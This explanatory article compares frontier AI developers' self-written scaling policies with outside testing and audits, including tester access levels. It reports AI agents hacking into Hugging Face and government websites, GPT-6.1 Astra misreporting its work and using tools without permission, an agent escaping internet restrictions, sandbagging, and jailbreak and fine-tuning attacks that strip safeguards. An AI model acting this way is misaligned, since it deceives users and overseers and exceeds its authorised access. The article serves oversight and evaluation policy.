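# Third-party testing of frontier AI models as an alternative to developers' own scaling policies

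## Scaling policies, outside tests and audits: what the terms mean

In third-party testing, bodies independent of AI developers examine frontier models and the developers that train them. A frontier model is a general-purpose model at or near the highest level of capability at a given time. Its developer usually also decides whether it is safe to release. Since 2023, Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and others have made that decision under rules they wrote themselves, called scaling policies. Advocates of third-party testing want outsiders to do some of this work or check it, but they disagree widely about how much.

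### How a scaling policy works

Nobody knows exactly what a new model will be able to do until it exists. In a statement for the UK AI Safety Summit, Anthropic compared this to a car industry where any new model might turn out to have a rocket boost. Precautions strict enough for the worst case would burden every harmless model, while lighter ones would fail if a dangerous ability appeared. To avoid this problem, the Alignment Research Center, a non-profit research group, suggested rules that take effect only when tests find a particular ability.

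The group's testing arm, ARC Evals, now the organisation METR, set out the idea in September 2023. METR's *Responsible Scaling Policies (RSPs)* (2023) describes a scaling policy as a statement of what level of ability a developer can handle safely with its current protections, and of the conditions under which going further would be too dangerous. "Scaling" covers anything that makes models more capable, from more computing power to better training methods. METR wanted five parts in such a policy:

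- limits: the findings that would make further scaling unsafe
- protections: the safeguards that the developer needs in order to contain catastrophic risks
- evaluation: a procedure for catching early warning signs
- response: readiness to pause if abilities outrun safeguards
- accountability: ways for others to see whether the developer is keeping its word, and for third parties to criticise

METR expected voluntary commitments of this kind to be insufficient, and did not intend them as a substitute for regulation.

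Anthropic (2023) was the first major developer to adopt such a policy, on September 19, 2023. Its core rules take an if-then form: if a model shows ability X, then safeguard Y must be in place. Under the rule on misuse, a model falls under "ASL-3" (AI Safety Level 3) if access to it would substantially raise the risk of a deliberate catastrophe beyond what search engines and textbooks already make possible. Anthropic used "catastrophe" to mean something like thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. ASL-3 requires stricter safeguards. Anthropic must protect the model's weights, the learned numbers that make up the model, well enough that terrorists or criminal hackers are unlikely to steal them. Before the model goes into use, leading experts must also try hard to get seriously dangerous help from it and fail. Anthropic expected this testing to take many dozens of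 hours per subject. It promised to pause training or delay release if the safeguards were not ready.

A rule like this needs tests to trigger it. Anthropic committed to testing after every fourfold increase in effective compute (roughly, the computing power spent on training, adjusted for improvements in method), and also every three months, to catch gains from later refinements. It aimed for the tests to trigger at one-sixth of the effective compute at which it expected the danger to begin. A model just under the trigger at one test could therefore grow fourfold before the next and still have only two-thirds of that compute.

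If a model triggered a test before the safeguards were in place, the company would stop training while it worked out what the result meant. If it found that the test was too sensitive, it could write a new one, update the policy and resume training. If it found that the model was close to the danger level, it had to wait for the safeguards before resuming. If the model was already past that level, the company had to lock down the weights immediately.

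According to Anthropic (2026), OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted broadly similar frameworks within a few months of its own. In May 2024 sixteen companies agreed at a summit in Seoul to publish theirs. Twelve companies had published policies by December 2025, and METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) compares them. As a group they are looser than Anthropic's. Nine of the twelve set capability thresholds, and eight include conditions for halting development.

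### Four powers that stay with the developer

Anthropic called this arrangement self-governance in *Third-party testing as a key ingredient of AI policy* (2024), where it also said that testing on that basis was insufficient. The term fits because the developer writes the rules, runs the tests, judges the results and can amend the rules. Anthropic keeps all four powers under version 3.4 of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), which took effect on July 8, 2026.

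Anthropic writes its own scaling policy, which it describes as "our voluntary framework". The policy is a little less voluntary than it was, since California, New York and the European Union now require developers to publish frameworks of this general kind. But the California law, as METR quotes it, requires a large developer to write the framework and describe its own thresholds, so the company still largely decides the content.

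Anthropic's in-house experts carry out the risk assessments. Outsiders have had some part in testing from the start. The 2023 policy mentions that the Alignment Research Center helped evaluate how well a model similar to Claude 2 could act on its own. But the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, an employee, make what the policy calls "the ultimate determination" on whether the assessment is adequate and what the company does next.

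The same two people propose changes to the policy, and the board approves them after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust, another of Anthropic's governing bodies. Anthropic used this process to rewrite the policy in February 2026, and the person who led the rewrite pointed out in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that the company had always been able to revise it. Other companies' policies can be revised too, since all twelve that METR compared provide for updates.

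Version 3.4 requires Anthropic, in some circumstances, to show its risk report, nearly unredacted, to an external reviewer and ask for public comment. The reviewer may publicly disagree with the company's central claims. About once a year, another third party checks whether Anthropic followed its procedures, but not whether the outcomes were good. Neither party can overrule the chief executive.

So different parties can hold the four powers. A developer can let an outsider run a test and keep the other three, and much of what people call third-party testing works that way.

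### Evaluation, verification, assessment, audit

Writers on AI use the terms "scaling policy", "outside test" and "audit" loosely. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026), a proposal with contributors from more than twenty organisations, makes the most careful attempt to separate them. Suppose a developer announces that its new model cannot break into a well-defended computer network and that its filters block anyone who asks for help with such an attack.

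An evaluation measures something, such as how far a model gets through a simulated network. Brundage and colleagues apply the word to organisations as well as models, but developers usually use it only for tests of what a model can do or tends to do.

Verification establishes whether a given claim is true. The tester tries to confirm or refute the statement about the filters. Claims can also be about things other than behaviour, and Brundage and colleagues give the example of a figure for the computing power used in training.

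Assessment is the general term for any work that involves evaluation, verification or both. It can be quick and informal, and can rely entirely on public information.

An audit is a more demanding kind of assessment. A qualified party systematically examines an organisation's activities, records, technology and claims to give assurance that its statements are accurate, that it meets the relevant standards, or both. In the example, an auditor might read the test logs, interview the staff who ran the tests, and check whether the product uses the same filters the company tested. Brundage and colleagues use the term "frontier AI auditing" only for work by third parties with deep and secure access to non-public information.

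An assurance level states how much trust an audit's conclusion deserves, given the access, time and effort behind the work. Two audits that reach the same conclusion can therefore have different levels. Brundage and colleagues propose four levels. At the lower levels, the auditor relies heavily on what the company provides, and at the highest, the auditor can rule out significant deception. They place the best current practice at the lowest level.

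An audit also needs standards to check the developer against. Brundage and colleagues name the company's stated policies, applicable regulations and industry best practice. If an auditor checks only whether a developer followed its own scaling policy, the developer is still free to write a weak one.

### Who counts as a third party, and what they examine

The terms for testers are less settled. Sources agree that testing by a developer's own staff is first-party, or internal, but they differ on how to class a firm that the developer hires. *FLARE-AI* (2026) classes contracted evaluation as second-party and keeps "third-party" for independent evaluators. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) calls the hired firm an external auditor, and counts as third parties only those the company has not hired, such as regulators, journalists and non-profits. *Outsider Oversight* (2022)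 reports an older convention in which a second party is the other side of a contract, such as a government department checking software it is buying. Under this convention, an independent firm hired specifically to audit is a third party, even if the company pays it.

Most proposals for frontier models use the broad sense of "third-party". Anthropic's 2024 post includes private subcontractors, alongside universities and governments. Brundage and colleagues also allow paid auditors, but they consider payment by the audited company a threat to independence and want alternatives explored urgently. The broad sense is convenient, but readers cannot tell from the term alone who chose the tester or who paid.

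An outsider can test a model by giving it tasks and studying what it does, or examine a company by looking at its security, records, internal use of models and decision-making. Checking Anthropic's ASL-3 rule requires both. An outsider with access to the model could try to extract dangerous help from it, but would have to inspect the company to find out whether a thief could get at the weights.

Brundage and colleagues consider even rigorous model tests insufficient on their own. They argue that risk comes from the interaction of software, computing hardware and governance, and that a model can do harm without ever reaching the public, for example while a developer uses it internally. Anthropic's 2024 post briefly makes a similar point, proposing that third parties both administer tests and audit the companies' testing procedures.

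### Information, judgment and the power to stop

An outsider could supply independent information, independent judgment, and the power to stop a release, all of which self-governance lacks. A proposal may include only one of them.

Independent information means facts that do not reach the public through the developer. *FLARE-AI* argues for it mainly on the grounds that potential testers outside the companies far outnumber those inside, have a wider range of expertise, and can respond quickly when a problem emerges.

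Independent judgment means that someone other than the developer decides what the evidence shows. This matters because test results are often ambiguous, so the conclusion depends largely on who interprets them. Anthropic reported in February 2026 that its models now passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low. But those tests were not strong evidence that the risk was high either, and the results of an extensive laboratory trial were also ambiguous.

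Outside reviewers can also judge a developer's work without gathering their own information. Anthropic's external reviewers comment on a report that Anthropic has written, and GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* notes that such reports still rely largely on self-reporting. A reviewer can find flaws in the report's reasoning but will have more trouble finding a test that the company ran badly or left out.

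The power to stop is the authority to keep a model off the market, or to halt its development, even if the developer disagrees. *Outsider Oversight* compares this to the US Food and Drug Administration, which can check a medical AI tool before it goes on sale. A body with this power still needs the other two, because its approval adds little if it has to accept the developer's tests and interpretations as given.

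Proposals differ in which of these they want. Brundage and colleagues want information and judgment. Their auditors would have deep access, choose their own measures, and publish conclusions that customers, insurers and governments can act on. They present auditing as a complement to regulation and do not propose that auditors block releases. Anthropic went further in one respect in its 2024 post, where it said it expected some form of third-party testing to eventually become a legal condition for deploying models widely. The company's July 2026 policy says the best arrangement is probably for third parties to govern all the relevant developers and determine whose safety arguments are adequate, though for now reviewers under that policy can only comment.

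Part of the disagreement is about what has gone wrong. If developers mainly overlook things, better information may be enough. If commercial pressure biases how they interpret the evidence, someone else should interpret it. If each developer would hold back but fears that its rivals will not, even an honest assessment of one company changes little, and the case for an authority that can stop all of them becomes much stronger.

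### From 2023 to December 2026

Proposals for outside audits predate scaling policies. *Toward Trustworthy AI Development* (2020) recommended independent auditors to address doubts about self-reporting, but noted that the field had no established techniques for auditing AI systems. The first scaling policy appeared in September 2023, followed by Anthropic's call for third-party testing in March 2024 and the Seoul commitments in May. Brundage and colleagues published their proposal in January 2026, a month before Anthropic rewrote its policy. In September 2026, six companies signed a voluntary accord with the White House that included outside audits. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026) reported that in December the six agreed to hire external auditors by the end of the month, but set no deadline for the auditors to finish their work.

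## Why a developer's own policy is held to be insufficient

Anthropic, which wrote the first scaling policy, was also among the first to say that such policies would not be enough. In March 2024, six months after adopting its own, it called testing under such policies "insufficient as it relies on self-governance decisions made by single, private sector actors". It wanted testing that the public would broadly trust and that would apply to every developer of frontier systems, as safety testing already does for makers of food, medicine, cars and aircraft.

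Anthropic left much of the reasoning unstated. Spelled out, the argument has five premises:

- The developer gains from releasing the model it is judging.
- Its staff miss things that outsiders would see.
- Outsiders cannot check claims that depend on confidential information.
- A policy binds only the developer that adopts it.
- The developer can change the policy.

Some of these are much better supported than others, and they don't all call for the same remedy.

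### A judge with a stake in the verdict

Under its own policy, a developer decides when a model is too dangerous to ship while also trying to build the most capable model, ship it quickly and hold its place in the market. Brundage and colleagues call this a structural conflict of interest, and they mention internal pressure on safety teams to narrow their work or sign off early to meet a launch date.

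A conflict of interest doesn't prove that anyone's judgment is biased, and developers also lose from disasters. Anthropic's 2024 post predicts that a major incident would lead to rushed regulation that is both stifling and ineffective, which gives a company a selfish reason to be careful. But that harm is uncertain, might arrive years later and would fall partly on competitors, while a company soon receives the revenue from its own launch.

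The most telling evidence comes from Holden Karnofsky, who led Anthropic's 2026 rewrite of its own policy. *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* describes how the old policy would have required Anthropic to pause or slow down, possibly for years, if it had found that a model crossed one of the higher thresholds. Karnofsky felt enormous pressure to conclude that the models lacked the relevant abilities or that the safeguards were on track, but doesn't think the company actually made unreasonable calls. Karnofsky was defending the rewrite and so had a reason to portray the old policy as harmful, but this is also an awkward admission for a company insider.

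The pressure Karnofsky describes should grow with the strictness of the policy. If crossing a threshold would cost the developer a year of sales, its staff have a motive to interpret ambiguous results as falling below the threshold, and many results are ambiguous. A developer that tightens its policy but still judges its own results therefore partly defeats the policy's purpose. An outside judge with no financial stake in the outcome would allow strict rules and candid findings at the same time. This would not remove the bias entirely, because any slant in the evidence the developer supplies would also affect the outside judge's findings.

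### What insiders miss

Even a company free of commercial bias could overlook a danger. Brundage and colleagues cite research on groupthink, the tendency of close-knit teams to keep doubts to themselves and explain away warnings. A company full of machine-learning researchers may also have few people who know what makes a biological weapon hard to build. It can hire some of these experts, but Anthropic pointed out in its 2024 post that certain national-security questions involve classified information, so only particular governments can test for them. A developer's staff also mostly study their own models, whereas a tester who works with several companies can compare their models and notice patterns.

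The developer also chooses which dangers to look for. GovAI found that when Anthropic rewrote its policy in February 2026, it removed radiological and nuclear risks and dropped references to cyber operations without explaining either change. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026), the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz objected that OpenAI and Google still treated cyber as a core test. Anthropic may have had a good reason. GovAI guesses that the company no longer thought these risks likely to cause a catastrophe, and notes that cyber had never been a formal category. Still, a tester working from its own list of risks would have had to ask Anthropic why it made the changes.

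The fullest reply to this premise is *Third-Party Assessments* (2025), a report from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members include leading developers. The Forum argues that outside assessments can complement internal safety work but cannot replace it, because internal teams know their systems and development processes deeply. It adds that few organisations can carry out such assessments rigorously and securely, and that few people combine deep knowledge of a field such as biosecurity with skill at drawing out a model's abilities. Without technical standards, assessors also design their studies differently, which makes the results hard to compare.

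Outsiders do face these limits at present, but the Forum also gives them three jobs, and its account of those jobs largely supports the premise. The first is to confirm the developer's own work. The Forum reports that rerunning a company's tests often exposes subtle problems, such as mistakes in the original setup, biased scoring, or results that change when someone slightly rewords a prompt. Reviewers might also find that a hacking exercise measures puzzle-solving instead of the ability to attack real systems, or that a company has treated a lack of evidence for danger as evidence of safety. The second job is to test the safety claims with methods the outsiders choose themselves, including deliberate attempts to break the safeguards. The third is to supply expertise or capacity that the company lacks.

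The Forum and the critics mostly agree that outside testers catch problems, but they disagree about who decides when those testers get access. In the Forum's scheme, developers engage assessors at the times and depths most likely to be useful, and share only the minimum information necessary. Internal teams' knowledge is a good reason to keep them closely involved in testing, but not to let them choose whether anyone checks their work.

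### Claims that nobody outside can check

Even an honest and competent developer can't prove that it is either. Brundage and colleagues observe that outsiders can rarely tell from public information exactly how a test was run, whether its result carries over to real use, or whether the company softened or withheld bad findings. Publishing more would help up to a point, but some details are trade secrets and others would make it easier to steal a model or get around its safeguards.

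Non-public information is expected to become more important, for four reasons. Developers may use some dangerous models only in-house. They may also publish less about certain risks as criminals and states learn to misuse published information. As systems grow more complex, their final outputs reveal less about how they work. And more capable models may deceive their testers or deliberately perform badly.

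Events in 2026 supported the concern about in-house models. According to *OpenAI scraps release of new AI model over safety concerns* (2026), a Wall Street Journal story carried by Mint, hundreds of OpenAI's internal agents hacked into the AI company Hugging Face that summer while working on a cybersecurity test. The Australian government and the United Nations later discovered that OpenAI's agents had used similar but less extensive techniques to get into their websites. Many of the publicly known incidents involved models that OpenAI never planned to release, which a tester limited to public products could not have examined.

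Secrecy also hurts careful developers, because if customers can't check safety claims, a careless company can make the same claims and spend less. Brundage and colleagues call this adverse selection and think audits would let companies compete on safety that buyers can observe.

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) includes some internal checks. Staff with regular clearance can read the unredacted risk reports, and any staff member can report suspected breaches anonymously. The company also promises not to use non-disparagement agreements to stop employees from raising safety concerns in public. These measures would make it harder for a few executives to hide something. They are less useful to a customer or regulator who wants to know whether a claim is true, since employees' silence is weak evidence and employees have their own stake in the company's success.

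### One careful developer among several

Anthropic's other condition in 2024 was that testing should cover everyone. An example with invented numbers shows why. Suppose developers A and B each have a model that would be safe to release after six more months of work. They share a market worth 10. If they release at the same time, now or later, each gets 5. If one releases now and the other waits, the early one gets 8 and the other gets 2. Each unsafe release also lowers both developers' payoffs by 2, the expected harm from accidents, lawsuits and lost public trust. The table shows each developer's net payoff, with A's first.

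| | B delays | B releases now |
|---|---|---|
| A delays | 5, 5 | 0, 6 |
| A releases now | 6, 0 | 1, 1 |

If developer B delays, developer A gets 6 by releasing and 5 by delaying. If B releases, A gets 1 by releasing and 0 by delaying. Releasing is better for A either way, and the same is true for B, so both release and get 1 each, when they could have had 5 each by delaying. A developer that releases early gains 3 in sales and loses 2 from the resulting harm, for a net gain of 1. Its release also does 2 in harm to the other developer, and does harm to the public that the table leaves out, but neither affects its choice.

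A promise to delay is therefore unstable when only one developer makes it. Once B goes ahead, A gets 0 by keeping its promise and 1 by breaking it. A is tempted to break the promise as soon as keeping it would leave A worse off.

Suppose a tester examines A but not B. The tester reports accurately, and if A releases despite a bad report, it loses customers worth 2. Releasing then gives A 4 if B delays and −1 if B releases, so A delays in both cases. B releases and gets 6. The public is somewhat better off, because it faces one unsafe model instead of two. But A ends up with 0, less than the 1 it would have had without a tester, so it has good reason to refuse a voluntary test. Brundage and colleagues similarly worry that if only some companies undergo audits, the responsible ones will bear the costs and the public will remain exposed to the weakest.

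If the tester examines both developers and the same penalty applies to both, delaying becomes the better choice for each, and both get 5. The penalty has to be larger than 1, the net gain from releasing early. If nobody acts on the tester's reports, the payoffs don't change and both developers still release early.

Karnofsky doesn't think the real situation fits this model, which economists call a prisoner's dilemma, because some companies not far behind the leaders would see a rival's pause as an opportunity. Suppose that B in the table is behind and a joint delay would keep it there, so that it gets 0 from mutual delay instead of 5. B then prefers a race to a joint delay. A penalty of 2 no longer works, since B still gets 4 by releasing while A waits. Holding B back would take a much larger penalty or an outright prohibition.

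Some evidence suggests that the leading companies would prefer a joint delay. According to Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called in September 2026 for the industry to slow frontier development so that safety measures could keep pace. Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk of SpaceX endorsed the idea. Even if all three are sincere, each could still wait for the others to slow down first.

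### A promise the developer can take back

Anthropic's revisions to its policy are the main example of a developer changing its own rules. The table tracks one promise, to hold back when safeguards aren't ready, through three versions of the policy.

| Version | Promise | Exception or condition |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0, September 2023 | Pause scaling or delay release whenever safeguards fall behind | An "extreme emergency", such as a reckless bad actor likely to cause an imminent global catastrophe |
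| 2.0, October 2024 | Train or deploy no model capable of catastrophic harm without adequate safeguards | Another developer passes a danger threshold, or is about to, without equivalent safeguards |
| 3.0, February 2026 | Delay highly capable models in two situations | Anthropic has a clear lead, or all its relevant competitors can make a strong case that their own models are safe |

GovAI describes the last step, from version 2 to version 3.0, as a change of starting point. Under version 2, Anthropic began with demanding safeguards and could lower them if competitors did not match them. Under version 3.0, it begins with more modest safeguards and will adopt stronger ones if others do or if it has a clear lead. Mowshowitz points out that neither condition covers the case where a strong competitor has weaker safeguards and Anthropic has no clear lead, which he considers the most likely one.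 The promises to delay also apply only to models above a very high bar, roughly those that could fit two years of AI progress at the 2018 to 2024 pace into one.

Other commitments became weaker too. Anthropic now recommends that the whole industry adopt security strong enough to stop other states from stealing a model, but does not promise to do so on its own. Under the earlier policy, if a model could do all the work of an entry-level remote researcher at Anthropic, the company would have had to explain how it had reduced the risks to an acceptable level. Version 3.0 has no such threshold. However, GovAI stresses that Anthropic did not lower any existing safeguard, and the company committed to keeping its current protections against chemical and biological weapons whatever its competitors do.

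Anthropic's main argument was that if one developer paused while others went ahead, those with the weakest protections would set the pace, and the careful one would lose its ability to do safety research. Jared Kaplan, its chief science officer, told TIME in an interview quoted by Futurism that it "wouldn't actually help anyone" for Anthropic to stop training models. In its announcement, Anthropic gave three further reasons: test results had turned out too ambiguous to persuade others to act, the political climate had turned against regulation, and a single company might find the strictest safeguards impossible. On the last point, it cited the research organisation RAND, which considers its own highest security level "currently not possible" and thinks that reaching it would probably take help from national security agencies.

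Karnofsky also argues that developers can be more candid under flexible policies, because they can admit bad news in a risk report without automatically triggering a pause. Some features of version 3.0 fit this argument. Anthropic commits to saying when its models pose significant risks in absolute terms, even if they add little to the total risk because of competitors' models. If a comparison with competitors plays a major part in a decision to go ahead, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust must approve the risk report, which normally needs approval only from the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer.

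GovAI accepts much of this. In its view, Anthropic could have kept the promise and fallen behind, kept it and then used the exception, or dropped it openly and added new forms of disclosure. It prefers the last. Using the exception would have given the company a reason to argue that it was adding little risk even when it was adding a lot. But GovAI also thinks that dropping the promise makes Anthropic more likely to release models with unacceptable risks, and that other companies may use the change as an excuse. The company also still sets its own goals, judges its own progress and decides what to redact, which GovAI calls "grading its own homework". A flexible policy removes one motive for understating risk, but readers still have to trust the company's account.

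Mowshowitz is harsher. In an earlier post in the same series, he argued that Anthropic had broken promises that people relied on when deciding how far to support the company. He quotes an Anthropic employee, Evan Hubinger, who had told a critic that the conditions for pausing were "very clear". He also quotes Oliver Habryka, who runs the online forum LessWrong and says that employees told him more than a dozen times that the policy bound the company. Karnofsky accepts that Anthropic was responsible for that impression, but replies that it had always kept the right to revise the policy. Habryka agrees with Karnofsky that dropping the old rules was right. Mowshowitz regrets losing them, though he would rather see Anthropic drop them openly than break them quietly later. The dispute is mostly about what Anthropic owes to people who believed in the old rules, and how much anyone should rely on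 the new ones.

Anthropic decided whether to keep the rules it had to follow, although changing them was not easy. Karnofsky began pushing for the rewrite in February 2025, a year before it appeared, and much of the press described it as a retreat on safety. Anthropic had already made smaller changes in October 2024, when it extended the longest gap between rounds of testing from three months to six. It also decided then that a model's ability to copy itself and survive on its own would prompt more testing instead of automatically triggering stricter safeguards. By July 2026 the policy had reached version 3.4. Some of these revisions may well have been improvements. Anthropic said, for example, that the three-month schedule had forced teams to prioritize frequent testing.

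This premise is the best documented of the five, but outside testing does the least to address it. Anthropic published its new policy with a list of changes, so people could see without an auditor that the company had dropped the promise. A tester can check whether a developer follows its current rules and can say publicly that they are too weak, but the developer can still rewrite them unless someone else sets them.

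But one provision of version 3.0 gives outside testers a role. Anthropic promises to match its competitors' safeguards if it has strong evidence that all of them can show their most capable models to be safe, but says it will often lack the information to know whether they can. Testers with access to several companies could supply that evidence, which would make such conditional promises easier to keep.

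### When self-governance holds

Developers do sometimes restrain themselves, even when it disrupts their plans. *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'* (Ray, 2026) reported that OpenAI confirmed on September 28, 2026, a day before its annual developer conference, that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to launch in October. According to Mint, the model was better than its predecessors at finishing difficult tasks without help. But in internal tests, it was more deceptive than its predecessor, sometimes misinforming users about what it had or had not done. It also went ahead without asking permission and turned to outside tools and services even when that might be unsafe. A week earlier, OpenAI had paused training on its most capable models after an agent got through a gap in its internet restrictions and queried a public chatbot.

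This is good evidence that self-governance is not only for show. OpenAI's own researchers found the faults, and the company gave up a planned launch because of them. It is less clear how far the case generalises. An agent that misreports its work and exceeds its instructions is a worse product, so OpenAI's commercial interests partly aligned with safety. They would not align for a model that serves its customers well but could also help someone make a weapon. The decision also came after a summer of embarrassing incidents. The public knows about the test results mainly because OpenAI described them, and cannot tell whether models that OpenAI did release came close to failing the same tests.

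The case also does not quite refute Karnofsky, who doubts that a scaling policy will make any frontier company slow down significantly on its own. OpenAI gave up one release and turned to making its next models safer, while expecting them to be even more capable.

Anthropic's earlier record also counts in favour of self-governance. In May 2025 it activated its ASL-3 safeguards even though it could not show that its models had definitely reached the danger level. To meet its standard, it had developed filters that block requests and answers related to chemical and biological weapons. Karnofsky believes Anthropic would not have made its models so resistant to misuse without something like the policy. He attributes this to everyone at the company knowing that leadership had publicly committed to the goal, so anyone whose work endangered it met resistance. This seems to have worked because the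 goal was difficult but achievable without excessive sacrifice. When Anthropic faced goals that might have meant stopping for years, it changed the policy.

### How far the argument reaches

The first three premises support having someone with no stake in the release assess the evidence and report the findings. The replies don't remove that need. Even if internal teams know their systems best, a flexible policy produces more honest reports, and a company holds back a model when it should, others couldn't be confident of this in a given case until an outsider had checked.

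The argument doesn't settle who that outsider should be, because none of its five premises favours private companies, universities or governments across the board. A government can test for classified dangers but has its own political interests, while a private firm may know more about AI but may also depend on developers for income.

The argument also doesn't show that a tester should be able to block a release. The last two premises do support something stronger than a report, because a report on one company doesn't constrain its competitors and a developer can rewrite its own rules. But in the payoff example, losing customers was enough to make both developers wait, so long as both faced the same test. A veto also has dangers. Although Mowshowitz distrusts Anthropic's promises, he takes seriously the objection that a government could use an arbitrary veto over releases as leverage over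 the companies for other purposes.

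## What access testers need and how it can be given safely

A tester with no stake in a model's release can still misjudge the model if the developer gives them too little access. Anderljung, Smith and colleagues pointed out in *Towards Publicly Accountable Frontier LLMs* (2023) that whoever controls access can in effect veto the testing.

Testers describe access to a model with terms from software security. Black-box access means sending the model inputs and seeing its outputs. Gray-box access adds partial access to the model's internals. White-box access gives full access to them, including the weights and the activations (the numbers the model computes while processing an input). Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026) treat information about the model and time to test it as separate parts of access in *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations*,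 since a developer can provide a lot of one and little of another.

### What a refusal shows

Suppose a tester asks a public chatbot how to make a dangerous virus spread more easily, and it refuses. There are at least four possible explanations:

- A filter separate from the model blocked the question.
- The developer's standing instructions, called the system prompt, told the model to decline.
- The model could have answered, but its training taught it to refuse.
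- The model doesn't know the answer.

A chatbot's refusal to answer a question is evidence that its safeguards work, at least for that wording, but almost no evidence about its ability. If the chatbot refuses 99 percent of such questions whether or not it could answer them, a refusal should not change the tester's estimate of what the model can do.

A model's abilities without safeguards matter because safeguards can fail. A user may find a jailbreak (a wording that gets past them), or a thief may steal the model's weights and train it to stop refusing. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Kolt and colleagues, 2024) cites experiments in which further training on a few harmful examples removed a model's safety measures almost entirely. So a developer that reports only results with the safeguards on can make a model look much less dangerous than it would be after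 a theft.

### From the public product to the weights

A tester with access only to the public product can learn how it responds to ordinary users and whether known jailbreaks work. But the safeguards hide the model's full ability, and query limits may leave too few responses for reliable statistics. The testing also comes too late to inform the decision to release the model.

Black-box access before release, with high query limits, lets testers examine a model before the public uses it and ask enough questions to find rare failures. Brundage and colleagues consider this access the minimum for an audit of a model. If a model gives a harmful answer to 1 question in 100, a tester who asks 300 questions has about a 5 percent chance of seeing none. Ruling out a failure rate of one in a million with the same confidence takes about 3 million questions. These figures assume that the tester's questions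 resemble those people will ask, but an attacker looks for unusual ones.

In the virus example, this access lets the tester measure how well the safeguards withstand sustained attack. Breaking through and getting a correct answer also proves that the model has the ability, but if nobody breaks through, the model may or may not have it.

Output probabilities make tests more precise. A language model writes in small pieces and assigns a probability to every possible next piece, but users normally see only the piece it picks. Suppose a model gives the right answer to a multiple-choice question 2 percent of the time. A tester who asks 100 times could easily see that answer anywhere from zero to five times, whereas the probabilities would show the 2 percent after one query. The probabilities also help testers develop attacks, because a tester can see that a new wording has cut the chance of a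 refusal from 99.9 to 95 percent and refine that wording further. They are less useful for a model that reasons at length before answering, because its reasoning may lead to a different answer on each run.

Many models write out their reasoning before answering, and developers may show only a summary of it. The full text can help a tester tell whether a model is withholding an answer or doesn't know it, for example if the model works out part of the answer and then decides not to give it. But Casper and colleagues note that models' explanations of their decisions tend not to match how they reached them. Testers can therefore use the text to find leads, but it is weaker evidence that a model lacks an ability or an intention.

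The most direct way to find out whether the model could help with the virus is to ask a version without safeguards. Developers can supply a "helpful-only" model, which has not been trained to refuse requests, and switch off the filters. If experts judge its answers to be correct and useful, the model has the ability. Bad answers suggest that it doesn't, but the tester may have failed to draw out its full ability, or the model may be underperforming on purpose, which researchers call sandbagging. Testing this version also doesn't show how well the safeguards work, so testers need the protected version too. SecureBio, an organisation that tests models for biological risks, asks for both.

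Testers who are allowed to fine-tune a model, meaning to train it further on their own examples, can bring out abilities that prompting misses. This access is especially relevant if customers will be able to fine-tune the model. Casper and colleagues say that getting the code and settings right often takes weeks, so a failed attempt may reflect a poor setup rather than a missing ability. A successful attempt can also be ambiguous, because if the examples contain much of the dangerous knowledge, the model may have learned it from the tester.

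With access to weights and activations, a tester can calculate which small changes to an input would do most to produce a harmful answer, instead of guessing. They can also alter the activations directly, or train a simple classifier, called a probe, to detect what information the model represents internally. Casper and colleagues consider a model that might flatter its users' politics. If no probe could tell from the activations whether a user had claimed to be liberal or conservative, that would be better evidence against this kind of flattery than any number of neutral answers. For the virus question, a probe might help detect whether the model was holding back. These methods are still imperfect, and a probe may miss information that the model does represent.

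### How much black-box tests miss

In 2024, when outside testers of leading models had little more than black-box access, Casper and colleagues made the main argument against relying on it. A finite number of queries can reveal a failure but can't guarantee that there are none. Studying a model's internals at least offers another way to look for evidence that a failure won't happen. They also pointed out that researchers had developed some of the most effective attacks on GPT-4 and Claude 2 by using the weights of an open model, then trying the attacks on the closed ones. Such attacks often look like gibberish, so a person typing prompts would be unlikely to find them.

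That example also shows that a black-box tester can borrow attacks from open models, and Casper and colleagues accept that some black-box methods are competitive, including prompts written by people. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* defends black-box access as a necessary minimum, because it provides evidence of how the system behaves and can be used however the system is built. While lobbying over the EU's AI Act in 2021, Google went further and argued that testing inputs and outputs would always be better than direct access to source code. This argument is somewhat persuasive for source code, since most of what a language model can do depends on its weights. It isn't a good argument against white-box access, which allows all the black-box tests and more.

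Newer research mostly supports Casper and colleagues. Charnock and colleagues cite studies from 2025 in which tests that tampered with a model's internals uncovered dangerous abilities that prompting had missed. But this evidence comes from open models. As of January 2026, Charnock and colleagues knew of no outside tester that had tried full white-box access on a closed model, so how much it would add to tests of closed models is partly a guess.

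Charnock and colleagues propose three Access Levels, which describe what a tester receives, not how far to trust the conclusion.

| Level | Access to the model | Information |
|---|---|---|
| AL1 | Black-box, including reasoning text and versions without safeguards | Minimal |
| AL2 | Gray-box, including output probabilities and fine-tuning | Substantial |
| AL3 | White-box | Comprehensive |

They think developers could safely offer AL2 now. They also read AL1 as the minimum under the EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which requires signatories to give outside testers "appropriate" access but does not define the term.

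Researchers do not yet define these labels consistently. Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert (2026) use the same three levels in *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI*, but move the full reasoning text up to AL2. Casper and colleagues count fine-tuning as white-box. Readers therefore can't tell from "gray-box" alone what access testers had, and testers would do better to list it exactly.

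### Access to the company

Someone investigating the virus question could save a lot of time by reading the developer's own test transcripts, which may show whether its staff ever got a useful answer from the unprotected model. The records and interviews that Brundage and colleagues want auditors to have could show whether managers knew about any such answer when they approved the release.

| Source | What a tester can learn | What remains uncertain |
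|---|---|---|
| Internal risk assessments | Whether the evidence cited supports the conclusion | Whether staff ran the tests properly |
| Decision logs and meeting notes | Who approved a release and what they knew | What nobody wrote down |
| Incident reports | How safeguards have failed in practice | Failures that nobody noticed |
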